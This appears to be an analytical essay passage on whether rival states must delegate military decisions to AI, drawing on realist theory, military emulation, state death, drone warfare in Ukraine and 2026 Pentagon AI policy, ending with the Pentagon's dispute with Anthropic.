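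Suppose a system has ten flaws and both sides put equal effort into finding them. If each finds one, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero days. If each finds five, the attacker can expect 2.5, so greater effort on both sides has helped the attacker. If each finds eight, the figure falls to 1.6, and if each finds all ten, to zero. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in a model of a ground invasion. Attackers at first concentrate on gaps in the line, but a large enough defending army leaves no gaps. They thought the pattern might also hold for defence against drone swarms but probably not for missile defence.

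In this model, AI that finds flaws cheaply has the same effect as increased investment by both sides. It could make attacks easier for some years and then much harder, provided that defenders find flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds the condition that defenders have to invest. An attacker with good tools does well against an organisation that spends nothing on security, even if the balance has shifted towards defence.

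If defence does win in the end, a state can protect its networks by finding and fixing its own flaws, without having to match its rival's ability to attack. The model concerns only how many flaws each side finds, so it also gives no reason to let machines decide when to attack.

Nuclear weapons reverse the usual meanings of offence and defence. When each side's safety depends on its ability to retaliate, a shield over cities is a threat, because its owner could attack without suffering much in return. Concern about such shields, which Jervis cites, led the United States and the Soviet Union to restrict missile defences by treaty in 1972. Missile defence is the easiest task to justify delegating to machines, since people react too slowly, but a highly effective system would also be the most likely to alarm a nuclear rival. A system that stops only short-range rockets or small drones wouldn't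 have this effect.

Some analysts fear that AI could enable such a shield to stop every missile, or could find the submarines that carry an enemy's missiles. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat these efforts. They add that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to attack. Military AI therefore belongs mostly in the top row of Jervis's table. Its column depends on whether attack or defense has the advantage, which probably varies with the task. A government that assumes attackers always have the advantage could repeat the mistake of 1914.

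### How defensive and offensive realists read the same facts

In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), Mearsheimer based offensive realism on five assumptions: states live in anarchy, great powers always have some ability to hurt one another, no state can be certain of another's intentions, survival is each state's main goal, and great powers act rationally. He argued that none of these assumptions alone would make states aggressive, but that together they lead great powers to fear one another, rely on themselves and seek as much power as they can get.

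Defensive realists such as Jervis and Glaser could accept most of this list and still reject the conclusion. For them, whether more power makes a state safer depends on the two variables in Jervis's table. Rosato rejects this approach and argues that structural realism explains the security dilemma better than offence-defence theory. A Belfer Center policy brief applies similar reasoning to the United States and China, and predicts fierce competition that neither can avoid.

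Both sides of the debate can cite the Washington naval agreements of 1922. Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its islands in the western Pacific. Each country could then defend its home waters but could not easily attack the other's. To Jervis, this showed how states can rearrange their forces so that both are more secure. An offensive realist would reply that Japan left the naval treaty system in 1936 and attacked the United States five years later. The agreements reduced the danger for more than a decade but could not guarantee what a later Japanese government would want.

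### Costly signals and future intentions

If distrust causes the problem, a peaceful state could try to prove it is peaceful. Andrew Kydd, an American political scientist, studied how it might do this with costly signals, gestures that a hostile state would be unlikely to make. His main historical case was the end of the Cold War. In December 1988, for example, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by half a million soldiers and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. This was a costly signal because a leader planning to invade Western Europe would have needed those tanks.

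The payoffs from the two games show that a signal isn't convincing just because sending it lowers the sender's payoff. Suppose that B will delegate unless A makes a convincing gesture, so that A gets 2 if it does nothing. If the gesture convinces B, a peaceful A gets 4 and a hostile A, which can then exploit B, gets 5, minus whatever each loses by making the gesture. If both types lose the same amount, the hostile state has more to gain from the gesture. But if a peaceful state loses 1 and a hostile state loses 4, because the gesture gives up weapons that only an attacker would miss, the peaceful state ends up with 3 and the hostile one with 1. Since either would get 2 by doing nothing, only the peaceful state would make the gesture.

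Gestures like this are hard to find. Yoder argues that most of the signals scholars have proposed would also harm peaceful states, since a country that cuts its forces is weaker against everyone, including third parties. When defensive weapons are both recognisable and more efficient than offensive ones, a peaceful state loses nothing by buying only those, but many hostile states would buy them too, so other states learn little from the choice. Yoder also thinks that rising powers have particular trouble reassuring others. China mostly cooperated with the American-led order in the early 2000s, but American observers knew that a hostile China would have done the same while it was still weak.

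A promise to keep humans in the loop is a poor signal by this standard. A dishonest government gives up almost nothing by making it, because outsiders can't see whether the government keeps the promise, and it can change the software later. Scrapping long-range drones, or letting foreign inspectors watch how operators use them, would be more convincing. Rendall and colleagues suggest that states signal cooperative intentions by sharing research on AI safety, as the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing research might make everyone safer, but it is a weak signal, since even a hostile state would prefer its rival's AI to stay under control.

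Offensive realists have a more basic objection. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, describes their view that inferring intentions from a state's military posture is a "doomed hope", because aggressors have reason to hide what they want. Even an honest signal reveals only what a government wants now. Gorbachev was out of office three years after his announcement, and nobody in 1988 could have known what Russia's leaders would want in 2022. Jervis himself conceded that leaders cannot bind their successors.

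The objection is correct, but it doesn't show that states must match their rivals. In the stag hunt, A needs only enough confidence in B for the current decision, not knowledge of B's future intentions, and it can reconsider later if it will still have time to respond. Mearsheimer's conclusion requires that a mistake be nearly fatal. If A's payoff for holding back alone were −100, A would need to be just over 99 per cent confident in B, and no signal could provide that. A small country beside a hostile neighbour with a much larger army may be in that position, but a nuclear power that can retaliate after any attack probably isn't, at least when deciding whether its officers should continue to approve drone strikes.

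## Whether states copy their rivals, and what happens to those that do not

According to premise 3, rivals either defeat the states that fail to match them or make those states conform. If so, states that compete for long enough should come to resemble one another. Waltz predicted this in *Theory of International Politics*, where he expected contending states to imitate the military innovations of the most capable country until their weapons, and even their strategies, looked much the same all over the world. Political scientists call this copying "emulation". They have since studied which armies copied which and counted the states that disappeared.

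### South American armies and the Prussian model

In *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army* (2007), the political scientist João Resende-Santos sought to extend Waltz's theory by using archives to study why countries copy one another's armies. The prediction that states copy their rivals fitted Europe well. Prussia borrowed heavily from Napoleon's innovations after he crushed its forces at Jena and Auerstedt in 1806, and France copied Prussia after losing the war of 1870–71. In the chapter *Arms and States in Nineteenth-Century South America*, Resende-Santos notes that by the 1880s the French and Prussian military systems overlapped so much that it is hard to say what was unique to either.

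South America is a harder test, because Prussia threatened nobody there. Chile nevertheless began adopting the Prussian system wholesale in 1885, including its conscription, officer training and general staff. Resende-Santos argues in *Military Emulation in Chile, 1885–1914* that this set a standard that all Chile's neighbours had to measure themselves against. Chile had just beaten Bolivia and Peru, so it wasn't reacting to a defeat. Andrew Kirkendall's review of the book, reproduced in Far Outliers' *Prussianizing Latin American Armies* (2009), explains that even successful wars had exposed how much these armies needed reform. The land Chile won also made its neighbours more hostile, and Chile started its reforms before the war ended because it feared that Argentina would attack next.

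Argentina followed Chile in copying the German army, even though many Argentines distrusted Germany because of its close ties to Chile. In 1896 Argentina's war minister, Guillermo Villanueva, warned that a country could no longer improvise an army. Two years later, as Resende-Santos recounts in *Military Emulation in Argentina, 1895–1930*, the journalist Ernesto Quesada complained of a military imbalance in favour of the "Chilean hordes". Argentina could afford the reforms, and by 1914 it was the strongest military power in South America.

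Brazil was the slowest of the three, although the first two presidents of its republic were soldiers who knew how weak the army was. Civilians distrusted the military, the national government was weak, and the state governments blocked compulsory service for years. Nobody conquered Brazil in the meantime. It later took its models from elsewhere. *O Exército Brasileiro e a emulação dos modelos francês e estaduniense* (2016) describes a long French presence in its army, followed by an American one from 1942 to 1977.

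Comparing Brazil's army with its navy helps explain the army's delay. Brazil ordered modern battleships from British yards in 1907, and Argentina and Chile soon ordered their own. Buying battleships required money and a shipbuilder, but not the political fight at home that the government had to win to introduce conscription. Even so, Brazil had trouble absorbing the ships. In November 1910, sailors seized the new battleships and aimed their guns at Rio de Janeiro because the navy still flogged its crews.

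Chile and Argentina behaved much as Waltz would have predicted, but we can't infer from these cases how often states copy, because Resende-Santos chose countries that eventually did. Copying also doesn't prove that a state was under pressure to copy. Theo Farrell, who studied the Irish army after independence, found that armies often imitate those of more powerful countries even when it does them no good. A constructivist would attribute this to shared ideas about what a proper army looks like.

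### Why threatened states copy late or not at all

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz sets out what he calls adoption-capacity theory. He argues that to adopt a military innovation, a state needs enough money to buy or build it and an organisation that can change its recruitment, training and operations to suit. The more money or organisational change an innovation requires, the more slowly it spreads. A state that cannot meet these requirements may look for a way to counter the innovation, ally with a stronger power or stay neutral.

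Horowitz tested the theory on four innovations with different requirements. The table combines ratings from a student journal's *Book Review* of his work with outcomes described in Chavez's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*.

| Innovation | Money needed | Organisational change needed | What others did |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-big-gun battleships | Medium | Medium | Rising navies copied them. Germany gained on Britain because it had no large, outdated fleet to replace. |
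| Aircraft carriers | High | High | Most countries preferred to counter them with submarines and anti-ship missiles. |
| Nuclear weapons | High | Low | Some states built them, but many that could have done so relied on the United States. |
| Suicide bombing by armed groups | Low | High | Al-Qaeda adopted it. The Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, which had older methods that worked, did not. |

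The aircraft carrier fits Waltz's account least well, because a navy could see its value and still fail to copy it. Britain invented the carrier in 1918 but was so committed to battleships that it used carrier aircraft mainly to spot for the battleships' guns. Japan and the United States had less invested in battleships and realised that a carrier could serve as a mobile airfield. According to Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, the Soviet Union then spent decades trying to master carrier warfare and failed. He concludes that emulation is much more complicated than the quick process Waltz first suggested.

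Critics think Horowitz has made his theory too hard to disprove. The *Book Review* says he never properly defines organisational capacity, so scholars may infer a state's capacity from its success. It also says his standard for adopting the carrier is so high that even France, which operates one with catapults, seems to fall short. In H-Diplo/ISSF, a forum for scholarly debate, critics of his treatment of suicide bombing thought a terrorist group's size was a better measure of its rigidity than its age, which he had used. The simpler point survives these objections, since the Soviet navy's trouble with carriers is hard to blame on a lack of rivals.

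Jeffrey Taliaferro, a neoclassical realist, focuses more on governments than on the weapons they might adopt. Neoclassical realists keep Waltz's account of outside pressure but add that domestic politics affects how a state responds to it. He argues that vulnerability gives a state an incentive to copy or innovate, but that its response depends on how well it can extract money and manpower from its society. That ability depends on the state's institutions and on whether nationalism or ideology makes people willing to contribute. He illustrates the argument with six great powers over three hundred years.

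Japan and China faced similar Western pressure in the nineteenth century. After 1868 Japan's new government abolished the feudal domains, imposed a land tax and conscripted peasants into an army that it later remodelled on Prussia's. China saw the danger and bought modern ships and rifles, but it left much of the money and many of the troops in the hands of provincial governors. When the two countries fought in 1894–95, Japan won easily and took Taiwan.

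Russia is a more recent example of delay. Dall'Agnol (2022), in *From Offsetting to Emulation*, reports that attempts at military reform in 1992, 1997 and 2003 brought no fundamental change, and that Russia began its largest reform since 1918 only in 2008. Evidently, a great power can put off a reform for sixteen years even when its own officials have been calling for it.

Other governments see a threat and barely respond. Randall Schweller, another neoclassical realist, calls this underbalancing and collects cases of it in *Unanswered Threats* (2006), including Britain and France between the world wars and the South American states that fought Paraguay in the 1860s. He blames divisions among leaders and within society, and governments too insecure to ask for sacrifices. Waltz cites the British prime minister Stanley Baldwin, who said that if he had called for rearmament against Germany in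 1935, his party would have lost the next election. Waltz treats this as a fault of democracies, which may respond to voters when they should respond to external dangers. It is also evidence that a domestic penalty can outweigh a foreign one that has not yet arrived.

### Nuclear and biological weapons

In 1963 President Kennedy worried that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s. Six decades later, nine countries have them. Dozens of others have the industry and scientists to build them, but most never seriously tried. These weapons should be the most likely to force rivals to match them, since a country with a few bombs can destroy the cities of a country with none.

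American protection explains more of this restraint than cost does. North Korea built the bomb even though it had one of the world's poorest economies. According to Horowitz, many capable states preferred the obligations of an alliance with the United States to the expense of a weapons programme. South Korea, for instance, gave up its programme in return for American protection.

Argentina is harder to explain this way. It had no nuclear protector, it had lost a war to nuclear-armed Britain in 1982, and its old rival Brazil was pulling ahead. The political scientist Schenoni points out that structural theories led scholars to expect a greater risk of conflict. Instead, Argentina stopped competing and made concessions on nuclear capabilities, defence technology and trade, and the two countries cooperated more.

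President Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in November 1969 is a cleaner test in one respect, because the rival kept arming. Nixon ordered the American stocks destroyed. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, then secretly built up the largest biological weapons programme in history. The treaty had no verification to stop it. For about two decades, the United States did not match the Soviet Union in a weapon that could kill on a vast scale.

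The United States suffered no visible harm from giving up its biological weapons. The Soviet Union never used its own against it or extracted any concession with them. The best-known victims were Soviet citizens, at least 66 of whom died in 1979 when anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk. Nixon's advisers had thought germs too slow and unpredictable to be much use in battle, and the United States could instead answer any attack with nuclear weapons. American officials also didn't know how large the Soviet programme was, so they never had to decide whether to tolerate it. But premise 2 is about uncertainty, and they could not rule out such a programme when they gave up their own.

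Ken Alibek, who helped run the Soviet biological weapons programme and later emigrated to the United States, wrote that he and his colleagues hadn't believed Nixon's announcement that the United States was ending its own programme. They assumed the Americans had hidden their work better. A good deal of Soviet effort therefore went into matching a programme that no longer existed. Realists can fairly cite this as evidence that fear drives states to arm, but it doesn't support the claim that the arming was necessary.

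### How often states die

Premise 3 also covers what happens to states that don't copy their rivals. Tanisha Fazal, an American political scientist, made the first systematic study of state death, which she defines as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. In *State Death*, she finds that nearly half the states on the map in 1816 no longer exist. Fazal (2022) reports in *The Return of Conquest?* that a state disappeared every three years on average from 1816 to 1945, and that about a quarter of all states died violently at some point. The world then had about a third as many states as it has now, so the same risk per state would remove about one a year today.

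Violent state death has almost stopped since 1945. North Vietnam absorbed South Vietnam in 1975. Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, but an American-led coalition drove it out within months. Fazal also counts some occupations that did not change borders, such as those that followed the American invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq. Even before 1945 state death was often temporary, as about half the states that have died violently since 1816 were later restored.

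These numbers are a problem for Waltz's selection channel. Even in the violent period before 1945, a typical state's risk of disappearing was only about half a per cent a year. A government could neglect its army for a generation and the state would probably survive. After 1945 the risk was so low that selection by conquest can hardly have shaped military policy. If states still copied their rivals, it was because they feared conquest or some lesser harm, or because they admired what others were doing.

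Rulers with secure borders may even benefit from neglecting their defences. Fazal cites the political scientist Boaz Atzili, who found that leaders of weak states no longer had to worry much about defending their borders. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, could concentrate on enriching himself partly because he didn't need a strong army to keep his neighbours from taking the country. Rebels backed by Rwanda and Uganda overthrew him in 1997, but they kept the borders and changed the country's name. Similarly, the Soviet Union installed a friendlier government in Hungary in 1956 without claiming any Hungarian land. A ruler may therefore have more to fear than his state does, which restores some of the support for premise 3.

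It isn't clear that matching their rivals would have saved the states that died. In *State Death in the International System* (2004), Fazal found through statistical analysis that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die, whereas the relationship between power and survival was "tenuous". Each rival fears that the other will seize the buffer, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone. The Sikh kingdom in Punjab hired veterans of Napoleon's armies in the 1820s to train its troops on European lines. It had one of the best armies in Asia, but Britain still annexed it in 1849 after two hard wars. Fazal notes that Britain signed treaties with Punjab but never set up a diplomatic mission there, a slight that often preceded an invasion.

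A realist could reply that Poland, Fazal's best-known buffer, was also badly governed. One member of its parliament could block legislation, and it kept a small army while Prussia, Russia and Austria built huge ones. Those three states divided Poland between them from 1772 to 1795. Poland might have lasted longer with a better army, so the effects of weakness and a bad location can be hard to separate in a single case. Fazal's analysis is more persuasive because it compares many states and takes power into account. However, a large army is evidence of copying only if it is also modern.

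Scholars also disagree about why conquest became rare. Fazal credits a norm against it that the United States helped to enforce. *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), a chapter by the political scientist Douglas Lemke, tests that explanation. In *How States Die*, Lemke uses a broader definition of state death that counts the collapse of Somalia in 1991, and he includes territories such as Somaliland that govern themselves without recognition. According to a summary by PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute, the norm seems to have lowered the death rate more for these unrecognised territories than for sovereign states, which is odd if the norm exists to protect recognised borders. If American power or nuclear deterrence did more than the norm to make conquest rare, conquest could return when either weakens. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 showed that some governments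 still attempt it.

### States that shelter behind others

Iceland has no army, but it has been a member of NATO since 1949 and nobody has invaded it since. Its allies, above all the United States, provide the defence that its own soldiers would otherwise have to. Arrangements like this qualify premise 1. There is no authority above states, but it doesn't follow that each must provide for its own survival, because some can rely on another state for much of their protection. Waltz allowed for this, writing that states may rely on alliances as well as their own efforts, and that nuclear weapons have changed how some states provide for their own security and possibly for that of others.

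Protection by another state is less reliable than protection by a police force, since the protecting state can change its mind. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in return for assurances from Russia, Britain and the United States. Mearsheimer had argued the year before that Ukraine should keep them because Russia might one day attack, and his advice looked better after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. But Moscow had controlled the launch codes, and Ukraine would have needed time and money to turn the missiles into its own deterrent. The assurances were also weaker than the promise of defence that NATO members give one another.

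A sheltered state can also face pressure from its protector. *Algorithmic Bipolarity* (Şahin, 2026) argues that the United States and China are drawing other countries towards their own ways of organising military AI, through technical standards, dependence on hardware and the need for allied systems to work together. A small ally might automate its air defences because the alliance's network requires it. Because that pressure comes from a demand by other states, it is not structural in the sense the argument needs.

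### Whether realists can explain every exception

Realists can explain each of these cases. Japan and South Korea did not need nuclear weapons because the United States protected them. Most navies did not need carriers because submarines and missiles were a cheaper way to threaten ships. The United States could give up biological weapons because they were of little use and it had nuclear ones. These explanations are plausible, and a theory that assumes states seek to survive should allow for states that find an easier way to do so than copying their rivals.

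A determined realist can find a shelter or a substitute after the fact for almost any state that abstained. Britain and France built nuclear weapons even though they were in NATO, while West Germany and Japan relied on American protection. North Korea built them despite having had a treaty with China since 1961. A realist can say that Pyongyang didn't trust its ally, but if an alliance counts as shelter only when the state abstains, the explanation is circular. Waltz made the same complaint about the claim that liberal democracies never fight one another. He called that claim "irrefutable", because a democracy at war is unlikely to call its enemy a liberal democracy.

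Realists could avoid the charge by saying in advance which states have reliable protectors, which have adequate substitutes and which weapons matter. Argentina would then be a serious problem for them. They could reply that it had little to fear from Brazil by the late 1980s, which is probably true, but that would mean Argentina judged Brazil's intentions well enough to stop matching Brazil, which no state can safely do under premise 2.

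A narrower version of premise 3 holds up better. A threatened state with no protector and no good substitute will usually try to copy a weapon or method that has visibly worked, if its government can raise the money and impose the change. Chile and Argentina around 1900 and Japan after 1868 fit this version well. China shows that such a state can lose wars and territory if it fails to make the change, although China was never conquered outright. A scholar could disprove this version by finding enough exposed and capable states that declined to copy and came to no harm.

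### Which states would copy military AI first

On this evidence, the early adopters of military AI should be states with a dangerous rival, money to spend and a government that can push changes through its armed forces. The leading military power won't necessarily be among them. In his 2018 article, Horowitz expected AI to appeal to rich countries with small populations, such as Australia, Singapore and Israel, because they struggle to recruit soldiers and can replace some of them with machines. He thought AI might also appeal to autocrats who want to depend less on soldiers they don't trust.

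Established forces may adopt AI more quickly for some tasks than for others. Horowitz contrasted Project Maven, an American programme to analyse drone video automatically, with the X-47B, an experimental drone that could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier by itself. The Pentagon went ahead with Maven, which threatened nobody's career, but the military declined to keep funding the X-47B, which could have disrupted how the services operate. An air force run by fighter pilots has reasons to hesitate over pilotless aircraft regardless of what its rivals are building.

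States that automate their militaries late would probably resemble Brazil in 1900 in having a weak central government or civilians who distrust their generals. States can most easily abstain if they have a dependable protector, a remote location or another way to deal with an automated opponent. Jamming a rival's drones may be cheaper than building a matching fleet, much as submarines were cheaper than carriers. Nuclear powers can forgo much of this automation if AI doesn't threaten their ability to retaliate.

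Cost is unlikely to hold many countries back for long. Training an advanced system takes a great deal of computing power, but running it takes far less, and Horowitz expected technology with commercial uses to spread faster than purely military technology. Delegation could take longer because it changes who makes decisions and which officers still have important jobs. Brazil bought battleships readily but took a long time to introduce conscription, and a country might likewise acquire military AI long before it delegates decisions to it.

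Governments would also find it harder to know what to copy. Horowitz uses the term "demonstration point" for the moment when an innovation's full potential becomes reasonably clear to others, as the atomic bomb's did at Hiroshima. Prussia's victory in 1871 persuaded officers as far away as Santiago, and they could hire Germans to show them how the system worked. If an army wins a war with AI-guided drones, foreign observers will learn that the drones worked, but they may not learn how many strikes a person approved. A rival that assumes people approved none of them could automate decisions that the winning side had kept for its officers.

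## From owning military AI to letting it decide

An army that buys the same drones as its rival still has to decide what they may do without human approval. According to premise 4, the army cannot keep up unless it lets the drones make decisions that its officers used to make. This premise is most likely to hold in combat, where a person who takes too long to decide may be killed.

### The speed argument

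Suppose a warship's radar detects a missile 30 kilometres away, approaching at about one kilometre a second. The crew has about 30 seconds before it hits. If an officer needs 20 seconds to study the track and approve an interceptor, the ship has just enough time to defend itself. The missile is then 10 kilometres away, and an interceptor of the same speed meets it five kilometres from the ship.

Now suppose ten missiles arrive together. Ten approvals at 20 seconds each take 200 seconds, and the second approval would come ten seconds after impact. A ship whose computer fires by itself can start engaging all ten at once. A side that requires human approval loses the exchange if the other side's machines act faster than its people can approve.

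Slower weapons cause the same problem if there are enough of them. The table uses the same 30 kilometres and 20 seconds, and leaves out the interceptor's flight time.

| Incoming weapon | Speed | Time until impact | Approvals one officer can finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast missile | 1 km/s | 30 seconds | 1 |
| Slower cruise missile | 0.25 km/s | 120 seconds | 6 |
| Propeller-driven drone | 0.05 km/s | 600 seconds | 30 |

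A navy has some ways to deal with this shortage of time. A radar aircraft that spots the ten fast missiles at 300 kilometres gives the crew 300 seconds, which is enough for ten approvals. The captain could also take 20 seconds to give a single order to shoot down everything coming from that direction above a certain speed. This would delegate the choice of individual targets to the computer, but the captain would still decide where, when and against what kind of object to fire. It works because almost anything that flies at a warship at a kilometre a second is an enemy weapon. A similar order would not work at a checkpoint, where a car approaching quickly could be a civilian's.

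Some writers extend the argument from interceptors to whole battles. In the essay *Beyond Belief*, Hill and Gerras (2024), two professors at the US Army War College, use "empowered military AI" to mean systems that make lethal decisions independently. They think plans to keep a human in the loop are unrealistic because the pace of future wars will overwhelm human decision-makers, who will cope by taking risky shortcuts. They quote Frank Kendall, then the secretary of the US Air Force: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose."

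They also argue that states are compelled to automate, in almost the same terms as the six premises. They write that Russia and China "will feel compelled" to build such systems for fear of an American lead, and that the need for a competitive edge will probably override any doubts about giving machines lethal authority. Moral objections, in their view, have a "dismal record" of limiting horrible weapons. They conclude that "we may need to enable the robot apocalypse if we want to avert it," and they want the United States to lead the development, partly so that it can negotiate controls from a position of strength.

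The essay gives less support to premise 4 than its tone suggests. Kendall went on to say that people could still supervise the machines, so he was arguing for a human on the loop. Hill and Gerras, like Horowitz, expect autonomous weapons to appeal to autocrats who distrust their own soldiers, which would be a reason to automate even without a foreign rival. They would also give AI systems authority only after the systems beat human experts in realistic tests, and they admit that this effort could fail after decades of work and hundreds of billions of dollars.

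*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) describes the same pressure with more alarm. Scharre quotes Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, who asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made decisions faster, "even if they're bad". Scharre compares this to high-frequency trading, in which firms that compete in milliseconds have contributed to sudden market crashes. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading for a set time when prices move too fast, but states would have to arrange any such pause among themselves.

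### Lost signals and too many drones

In Ukraine, the main reasons to automate have been jamming and a shortage of people. A remotely piloted drone depends on a radio link, which can be cut by enemy electronic warfare, hills, distance or the curvature of the Earth. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this dependence the critical weakness of today's unmanned systems. Losing the link makes human approval impossible rather than just slow, so the drone either carries on by itself or goes to waste.

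Both armies also counter jamming with drones that unreel a fibre-optic cable behind them. Jammers cannot interrupt the signal in the cable, so the operator keeps control until impact. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break, but it lets a commander match the rival's drones without delegating any decision to software.

The shortage of people is harder to overcome. According to CSIS, drones fly about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, and Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands every month. In October 2025, Russia sent about 5,300 Shahed-type drones against Ukrainian cities, along with 222 cruise and ballistic missiles. A small attack drone typically needs a crew of three to six. At four people each, a thousand drones in the air at once would occupy four thousand soldiers.

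Most of those soldiers don't decide whether to attack. In the crew that CSIS describes, a pilot flies the drone, an operator watches the sensors and looks out for jamming, an engineer prepares the explosive, and a commander makes that decision. An army could save most of the labour by automating the first three jobs and still leave the decision to a person. That would stop working only when the drones found targets faster than the remaining commanders could judge them.

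### What armed forces had delegated by late 2026

Point defence, the protection of a ship or base from weapons about to hit it, is the oldest and most complete case. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, both former Pentagon advisers, note in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (October 2026) that the Pentagon fielded the Patriot missile system and the navy's Close-In Weapon System in the 1980s, and that both can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human. These systems fit the worked example closely, and their long service shows that premise 4 is true of at least one military task.

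Several armies also have drones that can finish an attack after losing contact with the operator. One example, according to Just Security, is the early American Switchblade 600, which could pursue a target by itself once an operator had selected it, though a person flew it until the final dive. The Turkish Kargu-2 is a more doubtful case. A 2021 United Nations report described its use without a data link against convoys and retreating fighters in Libya, and some analysts concluded that it had chosen its own targets. The manufacturer disputes this.

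Evidence about the most advanced drones is no clearer. CSIS says that no one has fielded a drone that can do everything from navigating to choosing a target, and that Russia's V2U comes closest. Later in the same paper, it describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine". The United States appears to have deployed no offensive weapon of this kind. Just Security found no reports of one, but also no explicit denial from the Pentagon.

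Horowitz and Kahn think such arguments wrongly treat autonomy as a yes-or-no matter. People use "autonomous weapon" for anything from a cruise missile that can fly without GPS to a machine that decides by itself whom to kill. Horowitz and Kahn propose asking how much discretion a weapon has in selecting and engaging targets. By that measure, a Patriot battery has wide discretion over a very narrow class of objects. A count of "autonomous weapons" would include both the battery and a drone that hunts people across a district, although the two require very different degrees of trust.

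AI that proposes targets has spread fastest. Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, has grown into the Maven Smart System, which combines many kinds of intelligence. US Central Command used it during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026. CSIS reports that in March 2026 the deputy defense secretary made it a formal programme of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* credits Maven with making targeting decisions ten times faster without any loss of judgement, but offers no evidence that judgement did not suffer. Israel has used two similar systems, Lavender and Gospel, according to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*.

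Horowitz and Kahn would not call any of these systems a weapon. They distinguish between deciding to start an operation, choosing targets during it and using a particular weapon, and they place Maven at the second stage, where people decide whether to act on its suggestions. CSIS would classify software as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets without further intervention, whatever drone or missile carries out the attack. For premise 4, the classification matters less than how people handle the software's suggestions. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing unnamed intelligence officers, reported that some of them spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked. The Israeli military replied that its analysts were required to examine every target independently.

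If the officers' account is right, Lavender in effect made many of those decisions, but the speed argument doesn't explain why. In the worked example, approval takes twenty seconds and the missile leaves only thirty, whereas officers have hours to decide whether to strike a suspected militant asleep at home. The army had chosen to strike a very large number of people, and careful checks would have reduced that number. This gave the army a reason to delegate, but the reason came from its own aims and not from a faster opponent.

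### Official doctrine and spending

The clearest official statement of the American position is the AI strategy that Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026 for the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War (2026). He ordered an "AI-first" force, and wrote that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". Imperfect alignment here means that AI systems may do something other than what their users intend. One of the strategy's seven leading projects, Agent Network, develops AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

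Hegseth mostly wants the department to acquire AI quickly, which is different from the speed in the worked example. He wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he set up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not fixed by statute. An army could install a new model every month and still require an officer to approve each strike. Hegseth also described the United States as already ahead of its adversaries, so he was asking the department to stay ahead of what they might do rather than copy something they had done.

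The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027 makes its shift toward autonomy look more sudden than it is. The Pentagon asked Congress for $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and supply under attack (DefenseScoop, 2026). Almost all of it appears under the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which received $225.9 million the year before, so this would be a rise of more than two hundredfold. But a Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brings together "all unmanned efforts", including training and maintenance, so part of the increase comes from moving existing work under one heading. The money also pays for many drones that people will fly by remote control.

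The plans for the Autonomous Warfare Command are also largely about numbers and price. Vincent reports that it is due to begin work by 1 October 2027 and that its approved mission is to build affordable unmanned forces "while winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive things with cheap ones.

China has embraced military AI in its doctrine too. The Belfer Center dates the official adoption of "intelligentization" to 2020, as part of Xi Jinping's plan to modernise the armed forces by 2035. The term covers AI and other advanced technologies but doesn't specify which decisions Chinese officers will hand over to them. China publishes no budget for military AI. One estimate cited by the Belfer Center puts worldwide military spending on AI at $9.2 billion in 2023, with $38.8 billion expected by 2028. The American request for drones alone is larger than that forecast, a gap that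 mainly reflects different ways of counting.

Whether any of this amounts to an arms race depends on the definition. In 2021 Scharre argued that it did not. He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, in which rivalry drives two or more countries of similar strength to increase military spending at the same time and abnormally fast, by more than 10 per cent a year. American military spending on AI was then about $5 billion, or 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. Scharre added that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile.

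His figures are now out of date. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) put the whole American defence request at $1.5 trillion, 42 per cent above the current year. If Congress grants it, the United States will be far over Wallace's threshold. China announced increases of a little over 7 per cent in each year from 2022 to 2025. That is fast but not an arms race by this test, although outsiders suspect that the official figures omit a good deal. Scharre's broader point still holds, since he thought the competition was dangerous whether or not it counted as an arms race.

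### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Hegseth's January strategy also required officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. This led to a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and was the first leading AI developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth gave the company until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February to back down, according to ASIS International's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails*.

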